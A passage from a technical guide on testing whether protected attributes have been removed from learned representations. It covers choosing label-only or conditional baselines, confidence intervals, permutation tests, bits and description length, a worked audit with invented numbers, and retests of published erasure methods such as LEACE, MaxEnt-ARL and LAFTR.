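| imSitu, original | 68.26% | 56.46% | 76.93% |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.99% | 53.20% | 74.83% |

Balancing removed most of the dataset leakage but hardly changed the networks' margin over the matched baseline. The paper's explanation is that features can't be balanced unless they are labelled. If children appear more often in pictures of women and also in pictures of cooking, a network may use children to recognise cooking, even when equal numbers of men and women cook in the training data. The attack on the representation is therefore still necessary when a label-only baseline is near 50%.

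### Attacking balanced data

Balancing the attacker's data serves a different purpose from balancing the encoder's training data. If all four combinations of the task label y and the attribute z are equally common in the attacker's training and test examples, y predicts z with 50% accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the attacker's data even when they had trained the encoder on unbalanced data.

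In such data, an attacker that beats 50% is using information about z that h carries beyond the label y. If h depended on z only through y, both attribute groups would have the same distribution of h, because they contain the same mix of task labels, and no attacker could tell them apart.

Both the training and the test examples need balancing. An attacker trained on unbalanced examples learns to recognise y and use it to predict z. Since y doesn't help predict z in a balanced test, the score will understate what an attacker trained on balanced examples could find.

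After balancing, the score describes an artificial population. A balanced accuracy of 60% there does not measure how well someone could identify a hospital's tube patients, because a real attacker would also use the diagnosis. Balancing can also discard most of the data. The rarest combination in the radiographs, a tube without a collapsed lung, has 170 images, so a fully balanced set would have 680 of the original 19,237. Weighting the examples keeps every image, but those 170 then account for a quarter of the total weight, so the result is still noisy.

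### Why a score below the label-only baseline does not clear a method

Many evaluations keep the natural data and compare the attack with the label-only baseline. Suppose again that h adds nothing to what y reveals about z, and draw one person with the attribute and one without. If they share a task label, an attacker ranks them correctly half the time. If their labels differ, the attacker can do no better than rank all such pairs by label, as the label-only score does. An AUROC above ½ + |β|/2 therefore proves that h reveals something about z beyond the label, but a lower AUROC doesn't rule this out.

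An AUROC below the baseline does not prove this. The two-coin example from the opening section still works when label and attribute are associated. For 100 people with the 80/20 association, we can again define h as the exclusive-or of label and attribute, which is 1 when they differ.

| Task label y | Attribute z | h | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
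| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Of the 50 people with the attribute, 40 have h = 0, and so do 40 of the 50 without it. So h is independent of the attribute z, and every attack on h alone has an AUROC of 0.5, far below the task label's 0.80. But anyone who also knows a person's task label can determine the attribute from h without error.

This h is useless for predicting y, but useful representations can have the same problem. Suppose h is a single number drawn from a Gaussian with mean 2y − 1.2z and standard deviation 1. In the 80/20 population, the 2y term raises the mean of the z = 1 group by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 relative to the z = 0 group, and the −1.2z term lowers it by 1.2. The group means are equal, so h passes a linear test. No attacker that sees only h gets an AUROC above 0.65. But among people with the same label, h predicts the attribute with an AUROC of 0.80, with lower values indicating z = 1.

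When label and attribute are associated, linear erasure performs the subtraction in this example. He and colleagues prove that the conflict is general. If β is not zero and the average of some linear score differs between the task classes, giving the attribute groups equal overall means makes their means differ within at least one task class. Full independence has the same consequence for scores of any form. If h is independent of z but still informative about y, it must leak z among people with the same y.

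*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* infers from an attacker's low score that nothing extra leaks, which does not follow. The paper's network predicts smiling on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and the attribute to hide is gender. The attacker's accuracy was 0.548, below a "label-only floor" of 0.580, and the paper concludes that the vectors reveal no more about gender than the task prediction does. That floor is probably just the majority rate, since about 58% of CelebA's photographs show women. Attacker C in the table above also scored below the majority rate. The black-box attacker, which had only the predicted task label, reached 0.574, so the attacker with the whole vector did worse than one with less information. This suggests that the attack was weak at least as much as it suggests that gender was removed.

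### Measuring conditional leakage

The alternative is to compare people who share a task label. He and colleagues give the attacker y as an extra input, compute its AUROC separately within each task class, and average the results:

conditional AUROC = v₀ · AUROC(y = 0) + v₁ · AUROC(y = 1).

The weight of each class is its share of the within-class pairs, each with one example that has the attribute and one that doesn't. The label is constant within a class, so it can't help the attacker, and the baseline is 0.5 for any β. An average of 0.5 doesn't prove conditional independence. The attacker may be too weak, or a class in which it ranks people backwards may cancel one in which it succeeds, so the results should also include the value for each class.

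To see how much this matters in general, He and colleagues used the 85 CelebA task-attribute pairs from the LEACE tests described earlier. They had chosen 100 pairs in advance and kept those with at least 100 images of every combination in each test fold. |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684, with the highest value for smiling and high cheekbones. The vectors came from four general-purpose image models (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE).

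After LEACE, the conditional AUROC averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the model, so 91.5% to 97.3% of the original margin over 0.5 remained. Most of the remaining information is nonlinear, which LEACE does not target. But a logistic regression given the task label also reached 0.579 on CLIP's vectors, and 0.619 on the one-third of pairs with the strongest associations, which is consistent with the proof.

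The two AUROCs differed little on most pairs. The attack without the label scored 0.003 higher on average, and 0.008 to 0.010 higher in the third of pairs with the strongest association. When the association is weak, an evaluator can use either AUROC and reach the same conclusion.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

The association is much stronger in the radiographs (β = 0.77). On this data, He and colleagues compared LEACE with their own variant, TC-LEACE, which equalises the group means within each diagnosis instead of overall. The table shows AUROCs for vectors from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest radiographs. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

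| Measurement | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attack without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

After LEACE, the attacker predicted the tube label less well than the diagnosis alone did, so an evaluator who compared only those two scores would have found no extra leakage. A linear probe also showed no leakage, scoring exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker scored 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), while attackers trained on shuffled tube labels rarely exceeded 0.578. Even logistic regression reached 0.608 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.604 among patients with one.

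The usual AUROC can miss this because it mostly compares patients with different diagnoses. A test fold has about 284 images with a tube and 3,563 without, which makes roughly a million pairs, and only a fifth of those pairs compare patients with the same diagnosis. The rest mostly measure how well the attacker recognises collapsed lungs, which LEACE had made harder.

The choice of baseline also changes how the erasers compare. TC-LEACE leaks more than LEACE when the attack doesn't account for diagnosis. Within diagnoses, the two leak practically equal amounts, and TC-LEACE preserves far more of the linear signal for the task. The within-diagnosis comparison favours He and colleagues' own method, but they fixed that comparison and its margin before the main experiment. Neither eraser stopped the nonlinear attacker.

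One limitation of the medical evidence is that each test fold contains only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, yet pairs involving them make up just over half the weight of the conditional AUROC. The attacker's validation data had between one and nine such images, too few to select the best attacker by its conditional score, so He and colleagues used the overall score instead. This probably understated the leakage for the other two image models. With BiomedCLIP, for example, the selected attackers scored 0.648 within diagnoses, while the neural network alone scored 0.731.

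### "Nothing beyond the task" covers every attribute

A conditional test of one attribute supports a claim about only that attribute. Developers sometimes make the broader promise that a representation contains what the task needs and nothing else. Stadler and colleagues formalise this promise as the least-privilege principle. Their baseline is the fundamental leakage, which is the accuracy of the best guess at an attribute from the true task label y alone. A representation h satisfies the principle with parameter γ if, for every possible attribute, the best guess from h and y together is at most 2^γ times as accurate as the best guess from y alone.

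A theorem limits how useful h can be, assuming that every task label has nonzero probability given any input. If h satisfies the principle with parameter γ, it can improve the accuracy of predicting y by a factor of at most 2^γ over always guessing the most common label. For example, if h predicts a balanced binary label with 90% accuracy, the factor is 1.8. For any factor below 1.8, there is then some attribute for which using h improves accuracy over guessing from the label alone by more than that factor.

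The theorem does not rule out hiding gender in particular, because the attribute in the proof may be one that nobody cares about. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the set of attributes might soften the trade-off. The theorem also doesn't apply when the input fully determines the label, because one could then release only the label.

Their experiments show that the problem also occurs with ordinary attributes. They used 12 attributes of face photographs, such as smiling or heavy makeup, and trained networks to predict one while using gradient reversal to hide whichever other attribute had leaked most. The hidden attribute leaked less, but in every case an attacker could predict some other attribute with a gain over the label-only guess that exceeded the network's own gain on its task.

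Even perfect conditional removal leaves the fundamental leakage. In the same photographs, the label "attractive" had a correlation of −0.31 with "male", so a service that returns only the "attractive" label still reveals some information about gender.

### Matching the baseline to the claim

The choice of baseline depends on what the removal was supposed to achieve.

| Claim | Attacker's input | Baseline |
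|---|---|---|
| Nobody can infer z from h | h | Constant guess: 0.5 for AUROC or balanced accuracy |
| h reveals nothing about z beyond the task label | h and y | 0.5 within each task class |
| A network's outputs reveal no more than its labels would with random errors | The outputs | Labels flipped to match the network's accuracy |

The marginal baseline, a constant guess, fits privacy claims about people whose task label should also stay private. It also fits the fairness goal of equal approval rates, as in the lender example from the opening section. In both cases, leakage counts even if the task label alone would predict the attribute just as well. An AUROC of 0.804 on the radiographs refutes the claim that nobody can infer whether a tube is present, even though the diagnosis alone would give 0.886.

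The conditional baseline fits a release for an agreed purpose, where recipients are supposed to learn y anyway, and the fairness goal of equal error rates among people with the same true label. Success on this baseline doesn't support the marginal claim. When β is not zero and h is useful for the task, the marginal and conditional claims can't both hold, so no one can test whether "the attribute is gone" without first specifying which claim is meant.

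### The unedited representation as the upper reference

A score above the chance baseline indicates leakage, but to judge how much a method removed, we also need the same attackers' score on the unedited vectors. On the radiographs, LEACE lowered the conditional AUROC from 0.870 to 0.771. The margin above the 0.5 baseline therefore fell from 0.370 to 0.271, which leaves 73% of the original margin.

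The same final leakage score can mean different amounts of removal. Pont and Garth report that the unedited vectors have an adjusted leakage of 98.48% on Bias in Bios and 41.57% on Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments. An eraser that just meets their 10% limit therefore leaves about a tenth of the original leakage on Bias in Bios but about a quarter on Jigsaw.

Editing a representation can raise the score above its unedited value. An edit that uses each person's own z can add information about z, whereas one that uses only h can only make existing information easier to learn. He and colleagues tested an orthogonalisation method that uses z, subtracting the average difference between tube and no-tube images. Much of that difference comes from collapsed lungs, so when two patients have the same diagnosis but only one has a tube, the method subtracts too much and creates a new difference between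 them. With BiomedCLIP, a neural network's conditional AUROC rose from 0.803 to 0.946 after the edit.

If the attacker's accuracy is already at or below the baseline before removal, the comparison can't show whether removal reduced leakage. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* had this problem on all three of its datasets. On CelebA, the attacker's accuracy on the unprotected encoder was 0.569, compared with a baseline of 0.580. Accuracy was 0.172 for race in a second set of faces, where the baseline was 0.189, and 0.108 for groups of speakers in recordings of spoken commands, where the baseline was 0.127.

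The paper attributes the speech result to how the attribute was defined. The researchers had assigned speakers to ten groups by a fixed rule based on their identifiers, which are unrelated to how they sound. They then regrouped the speakers by the average spectrum of their voices. A probe on the raw audio features identified the new groups with 56.4% accuracy, against a majority rate of 25.1%, so the input did contain information about the groups. But the attacker scored only 23.3% on the unprotected encoder and 22.6% on the protected one. Either the encoder had already discarded the voice differences without protection or the attacker could not find them, so the 22.6% score does not show that the protection worked.

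## Decide whether the score shows leakage, and report it

Suppose a fresh attacker predicts a balanced attribute with 52% accuracy on people who were not in its training data. Whether that counts as leakage depends on how many people were in the test and how many attackers were tried.

### Sampling error

If an attacker's true accuracy is p and the n test examples are independent, its measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is near 50%, this is about 0.5/√n.

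| Independent test examples | Standard error | 95% interval around a score of 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.5 points | 47.1% to 56.9% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | 50.0% to 54.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 51.0% to 53.0% |
| 40,000 | 0.25 points | 51.5% to 52.5% |

A score of 56% on 10,000 examples is 12 standard errors above chance, so luck can't explain it. A score of 52% on 400 examples is inconclusive. Coin flips would score at least that high about 23% of the time, but the confidence interval also includes 56%, so the representation could be leaking as much as the one in Elazar and Goldberg's best-known experiment.

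The standard error of balanced accuracy depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With n₀ and n₁ examples in the two groups and an attacker near chance, it is ¼·√(1/n₀ + 1/n₁). If only 100 of 10,000 examples have z = 1, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, the same as for 400 examples split evenly between the groups.

The "±" in a paper often leaves out the uncertainty that comes from having a limited test set. Saillenfest and Lemberger average each attack over five runs and report the spread between runs. For one setting of LEOPARD on Bias in Bios, they report 54.1 ± 0.2%, where always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5%. The 0.2 doesn't measure how much the score would change with other test biographies. We can estimate that from the size of the test set, which is about 100,000 biographies and gives a standard error of 0.16 points. The margin of 0.6 points over guessing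 is nearly four times as large. They call such scores near-random, which fairly describes their size, but the scores are still evidence of a small leak.

### Resample people instead of examples

These formulas assume independent examples. Suppose 100 authors wrote 100 test tweets each, and the attacker responds to an author's general style, so it gets either all of an author's tweets right or all of them wrong. The test then contains 100 independent results, and the standard error is 5 points instead of 0.5.

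Real data usually fall in between. If each person contributes m examples, and ρ is the correlation between the attacker being right on one of them and being right on another, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)·ρ. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.05, this factor is about 6, so the 10,000 tweets are equivalent to about 1,700 independent ones and the standard error is 1.2 points. A score of 52% would be four standard errors above chance by the simple formula but only 1.6 by this one.

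The bootstrap doesn't require an estimate of ρ. In the example, each repetition draws 100 authors at random from the 100, with replacement, takes all the tweets of each author drawn (twice if the author was drawn twice), and computes the attacker's score on them. The middle 95% of the scores from 1,000 repetitions is an approximate 95% interval. With only a dozen or two people, the interval tends to be too narrow, because so few people can't represent the variety of the population.

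He and colleagues resample patients or photographed people in this way within each test fold. They use the same resamples for every eraser, which makes comparisons between erasers more precise. On the radiographs, the intervals for the conditional AUROC after LEACE and after TC-LEACE are each about 0.05 wide. The interval for the difference runs from −0.021 to 0.014, about half as wide as it would be if the two scores came from separate groups of patients. They note that their intervals leave out the variation from retraining the attackers. An audit can show that variation by listing the score for each seed.

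### Shuffled labels

A permutation test measures how high a score can get when there is nothing to find. It has four steps:

1. Keep the vectors as they are and shuffle the attribute labels.
2. Train, tune and select the attackers again, exactly as in the real test.
3. Record the final score.
4. Repeat B times and count the number of shuffled scores, b, that are at least as high as the real one.

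The p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B), where B is the number of shuffles and b is the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data. With 20 shuffles it can't be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048, so a convincing test needs several hundred.

The shuffling has to preserve the structure of the real labels. If the attribute belongs to the author, labels should be shuffled between authors, so that all of an author's tweets share one label. Shuffling tweets individually would remove the dependence within each author and make the shuffled scores vary too little. To test conditional leakage, labels should be shuffled only among examples with the same task label, which preserves the association between task and attribute.

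Retraining hundreds of attackers can take a long time. If the test people played no part in removal, training or selection, a faster method is to keep the attackers' predictions for them, shuffle the attribute among those people only, and score the same predictions again. This takes seconds, but it tests only whether these attackers' predictions are related to the attribute.

### The best of ten attackers

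Testing several attackers raises the chance of a false alarm. If ten attackers each have a 5% chance of passing a significance test by luck, and their errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. With 400 independent test examples and no leakage, the best of the ten scores above 56.4% one time in 20.

To avoid this, evaluators can select the attacker with the highest validation score and use only that attacker's test score. If the validation set is small, they may select the wrong attacker, which makes the leakage look smaller than it is.

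The alternative is to keep the highest test score but compare it with the highest scores under shuffled labels. For each shuffle, the evaluator scores all ten attackers and records the best score. This also accounts for similarity between the attackers. Three seeds of one network make many of the same mistakes, so the best of the three gains less from luck than the best of three unrelated attackers. The p-value is then valid, but the highest score still overestimates that attacker's accuracy. It therefore makes sense to use validation selection to estimate the size of the leak, even if the shuffled test establishes that a leak exists.

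Akbari and colleagues report a maximum for each eraser, and luck can only bias that maximum upward. Luck can therefore exaggerate a finding of leakage, but it can't make an eraser look safe when it isn't.

An audit of many attributes or encoders has the same problem. He and colleagues use Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the second smallest by one less than that number, and so on. When they tested whether TC-LEACE reduces task performance less than LEACE does on CelebA, the four p-values were between 0.014 and 0.039. Correcting for twelve tests raised these to between 0.056 and 0.109, and they counted the hypothesis as unsupported.

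This correction reduces false findings of leakage but makes a real leak harder to establish. A claim that none of twelve attributes leaks by more than a given amount needs a different adjustment. One simple choice is a 99.6% upper confidence limit for each attribute, so that all twelve limits hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence.

### Scores below chance

An attacker that is wrong about a binary attribute 56% of the time on 10,000 independent examples shows as much leakage as one that is right 56% of the time, because anyone can reverse its answers. A clue that changes meaning between the training and test data, like "bling" in the earlier example, can make an attacker wrong more often than right.

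Deciding whether to reverse the answers means choosing between two attackers, so the evaluator should decide using validation data from the same source as the test data. If the evaluator notices the low score only at the end, a two-sided test is the minimum, and confirming the result on new people is better.

Many scores below chance are noise. In an additional analysis of the radiographs, He and colleagues fitted TC-LEACE on the vectors to be released and attacked them with logistic regression. Among patients with a collapsed lung, the AUROC for the chest tube was 0.483. Even if every image were independent, the standard error would be about 0.01, so the score is less than two standard errors below 0.5. Reversing this attacker's predictions would probably not produce a useful attacker.

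A score can also be far below chance because of how the data were split. For example, suppose an evaluator has vectors that contain no information for 100 people, 50 with each value of the attribute. The evaluator leaves out one person at a time and trains on the other 99, so the training data always contain 49 people from the missing person's group and 50 from the other. An attacker that has learned nothing from the vectors predicts the more common value, so its accuracy is 0%. Reversing its predictions would give 100%, but wouldn't help anyone predict the attribute for a new person.

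Shuffled labels reveal this artefact, because the same evaluation also gives 0% for every shuffle. They don't reproduce the below-chance scores that come from fitting an eraser on all the data before splitting, because the eraser has equalised the groups under the true labels only. The true score may then fall below almost all of the shuffled ones. Whatever the cause, the best check is to test on a set of people kept apart from the beginning, because only a real reversal will still work on them.

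### Set a margin and give an upper limit

"Not significantly above chance" is a poor summary of a failed attack because small tests produce that result so easily. The phrase applies both to the attacker that scored 52% on 400 examples and to one that scored 50.3% on 10,000, although their one-sided 95% upper limits are 56.1% and 51.1%.

It is better to choose a margin before the test, equal to the smallest leak that would matter for the intended use. The evaluator can then claim that the tested attackers stay below this margin only if the upper confidence limit on their accuracy is below the baseline plus the margin. If an attacker's true accuracy is 50%, the evaluator needs about 620 independent test examples for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 55%, about 3,900 for 52%, and about 15,500 for 51%.

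The margin should be based on the harm a leak could do. He and colleagues instead base theirs on noise. They train attackers on shuffled labels, take the 97.5th percentile of the resulting conditional AUROCs, and subtract 0.5, with a minimum of 0.02. This gives 0.023 for the face photographs and 0.0785 for the radiographs, where they used 20 shuffles and one of the groups is very small. Such a margin is a cautious threshold for detecting leakage, because a score has to be well above the noise to exceed it.

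They also use the margin to judge whether TC-LEACE leaks more than LEACE, which makes that test lenient. With DINOv2 vectors, TC-LEACE's conditional AUROC was higher by 0.025, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.046. This increase in leakage is detectable but well within the margin. They state that the margin isn't a tolerance for additional leakage, but it works like one whenever a comparison passes because of it. A margin based on noise also grows as the dataset shrinks, so tests on less data are easier to pass even though they are less informative.

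An upper limit on leakage applies only to the attackers tested, trained on the amount of data they had. It accounts for chance in which people were sampled for the test set, but not for the possibility that a better attacker could find more leakage.

### Points, AUROC and bits

A balanced accuracy of 56% is six points above the baseline. The identity from the opening section implies that the total variation distance between the two groups is at least 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12.

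The score also implies a minimum amount of information. A balanced binary attribute has an entropy of 1 bit, which is how uncertain we are before seeing h. If we know the attacker's answer, the only remaining question is whether the answer is right, and that uncertainty is at most

H₂(0.56) = −0.56·log₂ 0.56 − 0.44·log₂ 0.44 = 0.990 bits.

The attacker's answer therefore carries at least 0.010 bits about z, and so does h, because the answer is computed from h. For small margins, this minimum is roughly 2.9 times the square of the margin, so a twelve-point margin gives a minimum of about 0.04 bits.

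One hundredth of a bit sounds negligible, but it is only the minimum. Here are three made-up representations on which the best attacker has exactly the same balanced accuracy:

| How the leak is distributed | Balanced accuracy | Total variation | AUROC | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every vector gives the same weak hint | 56% | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.010 bits |
| Two Gaussian clouds with slightly different means | 56% | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.016 bits |
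| 12% of vectors reveal z with certainty, the rest reveal nothing | 56% | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.12 bits |

In the last row, the attribute is fully exposed for one person in eight. A weak hint about everyone could give the same accuracy, so a privacy audit should also report how often the attacker is right among its most confident predictions.

Subtracting the attacker's cross-entropy on held-out data from the entropy of the attribute gives the leakage in bits. Software usually reports cross-entropy in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. For example, a reported value of 0.680 is 0.981 bits, so the leakage for a balanced binary attribute, which has 1 bit of entropy, is 0.019 bits. On average over test sets, this difference can't exceed the true information h carries about the attribute, because no attacker's expected cross-entropy is lower than the attribute's entropy given h.

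The difference can be negative even when there is leakage. Suppose an attacker is right 56% of the time but always assigns 90% probability to its prediction. Its cross-entropy is 1.55 bits, worse than the 1 bit of an attacker that doesn't use h. If it assigned 56% instead, its cross-entropy would be 0.990 bits. Attackers' probabilities should therefore be recalibrated on validation data before being used to calculate bits.

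*A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) develops the theory behind this measure. Usable information is how much h lowers the best cross-entropy achievable within a class V of predictors. The definition of guardedness requires this same quantity to stay below ε. If V contains every predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

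Processing a representation can increase the information usable by a restricted class of attackers, even though it can't increase mutual information. In the earlier example of two round clouds, adding the squared distance as a third coordinate gave linear attackers more usable information. A figure in bits is therefore incomplete unless the report names the class of attackers. The trained attacker's score also usually underestimates what the best attacker in its class could do.

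### Description length

Accuracy and bits describe an attacker after training, while description length also measures how hard the attribute was to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* explains it with an example in which Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If their shared model gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A good model therefore makes the message short, but Bob also needs the model to decode the message.

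With the online code, Alice doesn't have to send the model. She sends a small first block of labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible values. She and the receiver then train the same attacker on this block, starting from the same random seed, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels are sent. In the paper's experiments, the blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data. An attacker that learns from few examples encodes the early blocks in fewer bits, so the total reflects the whole learning curve. The paper's variational code instead counts the bits needed to send the attacker's weights, and weights that need less precision take fewer bits.

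In the experiments on the lowest layer of the language model ELMo, the online code took 173 kilobits for parts of speech and 302 for the random labels of a control task, because the probe needed far more examples to memorise the random labels. Accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode the random labels better, since the probe reached 96.3% on them and 93.7% on parts of speech.

In a removal test, a message shorter than the label entropy is evidence of leakage, because Alice encodes each label with an attacker that hasn't seen it. The blocks have to be divided by person. A longer message may mean either that there is less to find or that the eraser has made the same information slower to learn, which protects only against attackers with few examples.

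Saillenfest and Lemberger report both accuracy and description length, and treat a higher description length as better erasure. On Bias in Bios, the measures rank the erasers differently:

| Eraser | Attacker's accuracy (chance 53.5%) | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| FaRM, an earlier nonlinear eraser | 58.8% | 236.9 kilobits |
| KRaM, a kernel version of FaRM | 56.4% | 211.8 kilobits |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 193.5 kilobits |

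FaRM is the best of the three by description length and the worst by accuracy. The accuracy of 58.8% settles whether gender can be predicted, regardless of FaRM's long description length.

Their reported description lengths for tweets after erasure are between 309 and 336 kilobits. But the dataset has about 176,000 tweets, and race is a balanced binary label, so Alice could send every label without the vectors in about 176 kilobits. Perfect erasure would not require more than that, so the excess can't measure how well the attribute was removed. Attackers that are wrong with high confidence, like the one above with 90% confidence, could produce such values. An evaluator who reports description length should always include the number of bits needed to send the labels without the vectors.

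### A complete audit with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A company wants to share 256-number vectors of customer messages so that others can classify complaints. It has used an eraser to hide whether the writer is over 50, and it claims that nobody can infer this from a vector. Before the test, it sets a margin of five points.

The auditor has 20 messages from each of 1,200 people, none of which were used to fit the eraser. Half of the people are over 50, and each type of complaint is equally common in both age groups, so the baseline is 50%. The auditor uses 700 people to train attackers, 200 to select one attacker and 300 for the final test.

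**Attackers.** The pool has ten members. The table shows the best of each kind on the validation data:

| Attacker | Runs | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 | 50.9% | 50.4% |
| Neural network | 3 seeds | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| SVM with a Gaussian kernel | 5 settings | 54.6% | 53.8% |
| Boosted trees | 1 | 51.7% | 52.2% |

The SVM does best on the validation data, so its test score of 53.8% is the result. The other test scores are included for information and don't affect which classifier is chosen.

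If the 6,000 messages were independent, the standard error would be 0.65 points. Resampling the 300 people instead gives a standard error of 1.1 points and a 95% interval from 51.6% to 56.0%. The auditor also shuffles the attribute among the test people 999 times. None of the shuffled scores reaches the observed 53.8%, so the p-value is 0.001.

**Size.** The same procedure gives 78.0% on the unedited vectors, so the eraser has reduced the margin from 28 points to 3.8, or 14% of its original size. The estimated total variation is at least 0.076. The SVM's AUROC is 0.55, and its recalibrated cross-entropy is 0.993 bits, so the measured leakage is 0.007 bits.

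The company's claim is false, because the whole interval lies above 50%. The one-sided upper limit is 55.6%, so the auditor also can't say that these attackers stay below the five-point margin. An accurate summary is that the eraser removed most of what the attackers could find, but the vectors still leak the writer's age group.

The company then fits a stronger eraser. Because the results from the first 300 test people influenced that decision, the auditor recruits 300 new people. This time the selected attacker scores 50.6%, again with a standard error of 1.1 points, and the upper limit is 52.4%.

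Because this attack failed, the auditor has to show that it could have succeeded. The auditor plants a weak linear signal in the new vectors, strong enough for a perfect attacker to reach 55% accuracy, and the pool reaches 53.4%. A leak of that size and kind would probably have scored above the 52.4% limit. The auditor can now report that ten named attackers, trained on 14,000 messages from 700 people, stayed below the margin. Because the planted signal was linear, this test doesn't show whether the pool would detect a nonlinear leak.

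### What a report must state

A reader can check a removal claim only if the report contains the following:

- the claim itself, including whether it concerns h alone or h together with the task label;
- the exact vectors tested, and confirmation that the encoder and eraser were frozen;
- every attacker tried, with its settings, number of seeds and amount of training data;
- the number of people and examples used for removal, training, selection and testing, and any overlap;
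- the baseline, calculated on the test data, and the same attackers' score on the unedited vectors;
- how the final attacker was selected, and the validation scores of the others;
- the score with its interval, and whether the interval comes from resampling people or examples;
- the margin, the reason for it, and whether it was chosen before the test;
- the positive controls, with the weakest signal that the attackers detected;
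- the number of attributes, encoders and erasers tested, including those with unfavourable results.

The wording of the conclusion then depends on the result:

| Result | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| The interval lies above the baseline | "The attribute leaks. Our strongest attacker scored 53.8% (95% interval 51.6% to 56.0%), against a baseline of 50%." |
| The interval lies above the baseline, but the upper limit is below the margin | "The attribute leaks, but these attackers' accuracy stayed below our margin of 55%." |
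| The interval includes the baseline, the upper limit is below the margin, and the controls succeeded | "We found no leakage above 55% with these attackers and this much training data." |
| The interval includes the baseline, and the upper limit is above the margin | "The test was too small to decide." |
| The attack and its positive controls both failed | "The test could not have detected leakage of the size in question." |
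| The score is reliably below the baseline, and reversing the answers works on new people | "The attribute leaks through a relationship that differs between the training and test data." |

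## How published removal results changed under stronger attackers

Elazar and Goldberg trained a new attacker on representations of tweets and recovered an attribute that the training discriminator could no longer detect. Researchers have similarly retested removal on census records, motion-sensor data, speech and faces. The first test usually underestimated leakage, for reasons that differed by field.

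### Census records

Adult is a standard fairness dataset drawn from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and the attribute to hide is sex. Balunović and colleagues used it to test three adversarially trained methods, first with attackers from the model family used in training and then with stronger attacks. Because the groups differ in size, they report balanced accuracy, for which chance is 50%.

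The largest change was for MaxEnt-ARL (Roy and Boddeti, 2019), which trains the encoder to maximise the discriminator's uncertainty. The first attacker scored 50.00% and the second scored 85.18%. A score of exactly 50.00% should already have looked suspicious, because an attacker that gives everyone the same answer gets that score. For Adversarial Forgetting (Jaiswal and colleagues, 2020), which uses a learned mask to drop parts of the vector, the score rose from 66.68% to 74.50%.

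Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) reported the second attack on these two methods in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*. They wanted to know why they couldn't reproduce the near-perfect removal that both original papers had reported on Adult, so they trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the discriminator. It could not predict sex at all from the raw vectors, but a classifier with the same architecture could predict it after they standardised the vectors.

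For these two methods, the unscaled attacker failed because its inputs were poorly prepared. Scaling only shifts and stretches each coordinate, which the first layer of a network can do with its own weights. The unscaled attacker could therefore have represented the rule the successful attackers used, but it did not learn that rule in training. It is misleading to describe the successful attackers on these methods as coming from outside the training family, as Balunović and colleagues do.

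Gupta and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding batch normalisation to the training discriminator, which rescales values within each minibatch much as standardising does for the whole dataset. This made little difference, as a new attacker with scaled inputs could still predict sex. The test itself must therefore scale the attacker's inputs, even if the discriminator used normalisation during training.

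The third method was LAFTR, from Madras and colleagues. The attacker's score rose from 72.05% to 84.58% when Balunović and colleagues replaced its single hidden layer of 8 units with three layers of 200. The first attacker's low capacity probably explains its lower score, but that score was already far above chance and so was not evidence of successful removal.

Gupta and colleagues tested LAFTR's fairness by training income classifiers on its vectors and measuring the gap between men and women in how often each classifier predicted a high income. A few LAFTR models looked good with logistic regression or an SVM, but neural networks and random forests gave unfair predictions on the same vectors. On the researchers' measure of the trade-off between this gap and accuracy, where higher is better and the maximum is 1, LAFTR scored 0.264 with the SVM and 0.089 with the random forest.

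The forest also revealed the most leakage from Adversarial Forgetting on a second dataset, of patients' health records. The method scored 0.067 with the forest and between 0.156 and 0.185 with the other four classifiers. These vectors had only eight numbers, so the forest had few coordinates to search. Trees are a poor choice for vectors of several hundred numbers.

These methods' poor results could be due to bad settings, since both groups that tested them were promoting their own replacements. Balunović and colleagues tested one setting of each method. Gupta and colleagues trained 90 versions of Adversarial Forgetting and ten of MaxEnt-ARL, and none reached a low gap on Adult with any of the five classifiers, which makes bad settings a less likely explanation.

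Fair Normalizing Flows, the replacement that Balunović and colleagues propose, stayed within its claimed limit on leakage when they attacked it. The attacker scored 59.56% at predicting sex, which is almost ten points above chance but below the 61.12% they had calculated as the maximum for any attacker, given their estimate of the data's distribution. Task accuracy was 84.43%, against about 86% for the three older methods. Their wider check of these limits used attackers with two hidden layers of 50 units, smaller than the network that did so well against LAFTR.

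The unstable results across random seeds in their synthetic example are a further reason not to judge a method by a single encoder.

### Motion sensors, voices and face photographs

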